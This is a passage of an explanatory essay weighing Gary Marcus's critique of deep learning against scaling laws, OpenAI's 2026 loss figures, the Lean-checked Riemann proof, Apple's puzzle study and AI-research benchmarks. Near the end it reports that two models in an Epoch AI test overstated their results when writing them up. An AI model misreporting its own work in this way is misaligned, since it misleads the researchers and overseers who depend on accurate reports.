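Sutton gave no figure for how much a model improves with more computation. A year later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) provided one in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They measured each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. A model gives every possible token a probability, and its error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that came next.

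When a model has enough data and a suitable size for the computation available, the loss follows a power law:

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here C is the computation in petaflop/s-days, each of which is about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 with one petaflop/s-day and 2.37 with ten, a drop of 11%. This means the geometric average of the probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from about 7% to about 9.4%. Every further tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by another 11%, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

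The improvement was predictable, although this return looks poor and Kaplan and colleagues wrote of "diminishing returns". The trend held across eight orders of magnitude of computation, so a laboratory could estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

Kaplan and colleagues also expected the loss to level off above zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They calculated that their formulas would contradict one another at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation and a loss of 1.7, and suggested that a model might have extracted all the reliable information in text by that point. They warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten. Laboratories have since used far more computation than that, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cites OpenAI's latest figures as evidence against a plateau.

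The formula doesn't show what a model with a loss of 2.37 can do that a model with a loss of 2.66 can't. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this and compared it to economic growth, which doesn't show which technologies lie behind it. They hoped that smooth improvement in the loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Marcus saw no reason to expect that a lower loss would bring comprehension. The formula supports neither view, because it only predicts the loss.

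Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 image network and later co-founded OpenAI, gave the best-known argument for the hopeful reading. In a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, he asked his audience to imagine a detective novel that ends just as the detective is about to name the criminal. Predicting that name requires following the plot, but it is only one word in the book, so getting it right hardly changes the average loss. A small drop in loss could therefore reflect a large gain in understanding, although it could also come from many trivial improvements.

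OpenAI's later figures show how little can be predicted about a model's abilities from its loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the loss on OpenAI's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 then began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. There was no indication in the earlier figures that this would happen at 0.76.

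Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, still calls loss "an excellent research tool". But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he stressed that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss in his figures, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. The difference in scores arose after the stage of training that the loss measures.

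### Answers to Marcus

Hinton has answered Marcus by arguing that symbols are unnecessary. According to Marcus's 2022 essay, Hinton compared them to the aether, the substance that physicists once believed carried light, and told European leaders that investing further in symbol manipulation would be "a huge mistake". In 2020 he said that deep learning would "be able to do everything". Marcus complained that Hinton had never given him a detailed argument, but this is only Marcus's side of a long quarrel.

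Hinton once gave a numerical argument for scaling, which Mitchell quoted as an example of overconfidence. The brain has trillions of connections and the largest networks of the time had billions, so he thought the networks were "a few orders of magnitude off" and that better hardware would close the gap. In Marcus's terms, Hinton was treating the distance to the moon as known and the ladder as merely too short. His argument assumes that the number of connections is what matters, which is the point in dispute.

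About a month after Marcus's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ridiculed it. OpenAI had just shown a new version of its image generator, DALL-E. The pictures were good evidence that deep learning was still improving, but not evidence against Marcus's complaints about reasoning and truthfulness.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more serious case in November 2026, when he wrote that developers use a variety of methods, but that these are mostly "*harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Marcus had said that spring that the harness was symbolic AI and deserved the credit for recent progress.

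## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Marcus and his critics largely agree on what AI systems did in 2026. They disagree about whether the weaknesses he listed in 2012 persist, whether today's systems are still the ladder he was talking about, and what would count as reaching the moon.

### The four weaknesses today

A good test of causal reasoning lets the system intervene. In one such test from developmental psychology, a machine lights up when a child puts the right objects, called "blickets", on it. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a text version, in which they chose objects to try and then had to say which were blickets. The models did well when any one blicket would start the machine, and much worse when it took several together. Adults show a similar bias. The models' bias shrank when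 the researchers had them list and eliminate possible explanations. Models of early 2025 could therefore learn about causes by intervening, though unevenly, which is hard to reconcile with Marcus's unqualified statement that deep learning lacked ways of representing causes.

The evidence on relations such as "sibling" is more mixed. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested models on invented facts, for example that one made-up creature is more dangerous than another. Models could usually say which creature was less dangerous when the fact was in the prompt, but often couldn't when they had learned it through further training. This failure after training resembles that of the small networks Marcus described in 1998, although developers can often avoid it by putting the facts in the prompt.

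Marcus put his worry about "identical to" more generally in an interview with Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*. He said that neural networks work with something like a list of the even numbers and don't grasp what "even number" means. Asking a model to define "even" proves little, since the definition is in its training data. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a new rule, which may depend on whether two shapes are the same, and the model must apply the rule to another grid. Language models scored in the low single digits when the test came out in March 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026. Developers can train models on similar public puzzles, which probably helped, but memorising old answers would not be enough to solve puzzles with new rules.

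Chang and colleagues (2025) built *Global PIQA* to test everyday knowledge of objects. Each question gives two ways of doing a practical task, and the model has to pick the one that would work. Researchers from 65 countries wrote the questions by hand in more than 100 languages. The best models did well overall, but their accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in languages with little training data. Objects behave the same way whatever the language, so a system with a firm grasp of them shouldn't lose so much accuracy. Some of the gap may come from not understanding the language or the local customs. Even so, of the results in this group, this one best fits Marcus's view that networks do badly far from their training examples.

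### Seventeen million lines of logic

Mathematics gives the strongest evidence on logical inference. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day there was a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

A month later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the prime numbers and had been open for 167 years. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof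 the day after its release.

Nobody can yet follow the proof's argument. De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians want proofs they can understand and share, and that a checked proof without insight falls short of that. This is a reasonable complaint about the proof's value to mathematicians, but it doesn't count against the proof as an example of logical inference, because a Lean proof leaves no step to intuition.

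Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but argued that people were misreading it. Alpöge had guided the work for months. He and Claude had relied on Lean, which Marcus classes as symbolic AI, and on Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people had formalised over several years. Marcus doubted that the method would work in medicine or business, where no program can check an answer so exactly. He compared the result to Deep Blue's brute-force victory over Kasparov, which "didn't generalize to all that much else". He also criticised the proof for being 250,000 pages long, but Alpöge admitted the next day that this figure was a joke and that the real one was 60,000.

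He is right that the checker matters. One bad line can invalidate a proof, so a system working without a checker would need an error rate below about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of getting all 17 million right. With Lean, the system can find a mistake and try again. But Lean mostly rejects bad steps and fills in routine ones. It doesn't show which of the many valid steps lead towards the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude and Alpöge had to find those. The local smoothing proof also seems to have existed before its Lean version, which suggests that Lean confirmed that argument rather than supplying it.

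### Apple's puzzles

Marcus wrote *A knockout blow for LLMs* about a study whose result looks like the opposite of what these proofs show. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple gave language models four kinds of puzzle. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so adding disks makes the puzzle harder without changing the rules. The team gave each model 25 attempts at every puzzle and checked each move with a simulator.

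"The Illusion of Thinking," a 2025 paper from Apple, compared models that write out long reasoning before they answer with similar models that don't. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better. The reasoning models won at medium difficulty, and on hard puzzles both kinds scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but failed with ten, which take 1,023. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, the models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made little difference, so part of their problem was carrying out a procedure, not just discovering one.

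Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), began as a joke, with an AI model as co-author, but it contained serious objections. Apple's team had marked the models wrong for not solving some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to list their moves. When he asked them instead for a short program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle, they wrote one.

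The objection that the models lacked room to write out their answers holds only for the tallest towers. At roughly ten tokens a move, 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed, but ten disks need only about 10,000. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran the experiments, with similarly mixed results. The models handled solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers, but still stumbled on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks.

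Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). They gave a small, cheap model the strategy and the current position, and asked it for only one move at a time. Several copies of the model voted on each move until one answer was far enough ahead, and an ordinary program kept track of the disks. The collapse Apple measured therefore occurred when a model worked alone in one long answer, but it did not limit what developers could build with such models.

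A test that combined the weaknesses Marcus listed in 2012 would settle whether they persist. After a model's training had ended, testers would invent a small world with its own objects, causes and family relations, and explain it once in words. The model would have to answer long chains of questions about that world without running code. If it matched careful people as the chains grew longer, Marcus's list would be obsolete. If its errors rose steeply while people's didn't, he could fairly say that the weaknesses had disappeared only on more familiar problems.

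### The same ladder?

Marcus counts the systems that succeeded with outside help as evidence for his position. He told Hoffmann that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is neurosymbolic, and he says the same of language models with a Python interpreter or a proof checker. On this view, AI advanced once developers added the symbols he had been recommending.

The charge that Marcus is redefining his claim after the fact is partly unfair, because he was already praising ensembles of techniques in 2012. But he expected deep learning to do much of the perceiving and symbolic methods to do the abstract reasoning. In the Riemann proof, Claude did much of the reasoning and the symbolic program checked it. Lean and Mathlib had been available for years before 2026 without weaker models proving anything comparable, so better networks must account for much of the difference.

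The term "neurosymbolic" also explains little if it covers any neural network combined with ordinary code. It would then include the network that won the image contest in 2012, because a conventional program cut each picture into several crops and averaged the network's predictions. Under that definition, Marcus could never be wrong about the need for symbols, because every neural network so far has been run with a program around it.

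Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits it with much of the capability gain from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning adjusts the connections of the same network and adds no rules, so it is deep learning. But in the version that Raschka calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a symbolic program often marks the answers, for instance by running the model's code, and so helps train the network without becoming part of it.

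The timing supports the view that this stage mattered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities began to rise faster on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. Developers were then both using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, adds that OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, and suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later. If so, bigger versions of the 2022 recipe would not have produced this progress alone, which favours Marcus's view of scaling but not his view of deep learning.

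### A sudden fall in the loss

The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 complicate this, because they cover only the stage before reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Across 13 models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If computation grows at a steady rate, standard scaling laws predict that the loss will fall more slowly over time, because each tenfold increase in computation removes the same percentage of a shrinking loss.

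By the 2020 scaling law, starting from a loss of 0.9, computation would have to grow about 1.6-fold a year to produce the old pace and about 45-fold a year to produce the new one. These are rough estimates, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted their formula to ordinary text, not to OpenAI's code, but 45-fold is far more than a company can get just by buying chips at the usual rate.

Better methods can reduce the computation that training needs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published recipes and data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together these gains multiply to about 44, nearly the same as the factor above, but they took six years. Improvements at their usual pace therefore can't explain what happened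 at OpenAI in 2026 either.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an undramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so when it fixed the problem, two years of research and a stock of unused computing power took effect together. The earlier figures fit this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anyone who saw only those models would have had good reason to say that pretraining had hit a wall. By 2026 OpenAI was past it.

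The measurements could also be misleading. OpenAI has only a small amount of unseen code to test on. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Two broad indices of capability show no matching break.

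The analysis is therefore evidence against a ceiling on pretraining at the level of 2023 to 2025, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale. The effects of scale and of new methods may not be separable. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. A laboratory that adopts such a method and also uses ten times the computation can't use simple subtraction to work out how much each contributed.

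OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the chart Raschka has asked for, which would plot loss against the computation used, along with results for old methods at the new scale and new methods at the old one. To test the argument about symbols, researchers could compare a 2024 model and a 2026 model, first with the same tools and then with none. If the newer model kept most of its lead without tools, most of the improvement would be due to the network, but if the lead disappeared, Marcus would have a strong case.

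### Where is the moon?

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Proving the Riemann hypothesis counts for little under that definition, because few people earn a living by proving conjectures. Marcus's reason for denying that AGI has arrived is similar to the charter's requirement of autonomy. He wrote in his November post that if AGI had arrived, Alpöge would not have been needed as a guide.

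Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with Hendrycks, Song and many others (2025), which proposes that an AGI should match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, mathematics and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A system could therefore be superhuman in mathematics and still fall short of AGI on this definition, while doing a great deal of the paid work that OpenAI's definition is based on.

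Marcus was more concrete in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a bet on five tasks he thought AI would not manage by 2029. They were following a film, following a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description, and translating arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. He would lose if AI could do any three. The Lean version of the local smoothing proof suggests that the last task is close or already done, though it is only one proof and the task covers arbitrary ones. Marcus hasn't changed his position on films. He told Hoffmann that he would be "genuinely impressed" by a system that understood new ones as reliably as an average person does, including why a line is funny or why a twist changes everything.

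Many AI researchers now care more about another milestone, the point when AI can do AI research. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

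AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and contrasts such research with tasks where success is easy to verify. That contrast resembles Marcus's explanation of the Riemann proof. Epoch's task doesn't fit the contrast neatly, though, because it is possible to measure whether a training method works. Measuring this is slow and expensive compared with a check in Lean, which may be why the models benefited less from it. Epoch's task is also only one example, and models change quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

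No single result can settle what counts as the moon, because people can choose different goals, but they can choose them before seeing the results, as Marcus did with his five tasks. Epoch AI has done something similar for AI research by dividing it into more than sixty tasks and rating from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each one. If every task reached 5 and a laboratory's models then produced a better successor without human help, anyone who had accepted the list beforehand would find it very hard to maintain that the ladder had stopped short. The successor might still fail Marcus's task of understanding a film.
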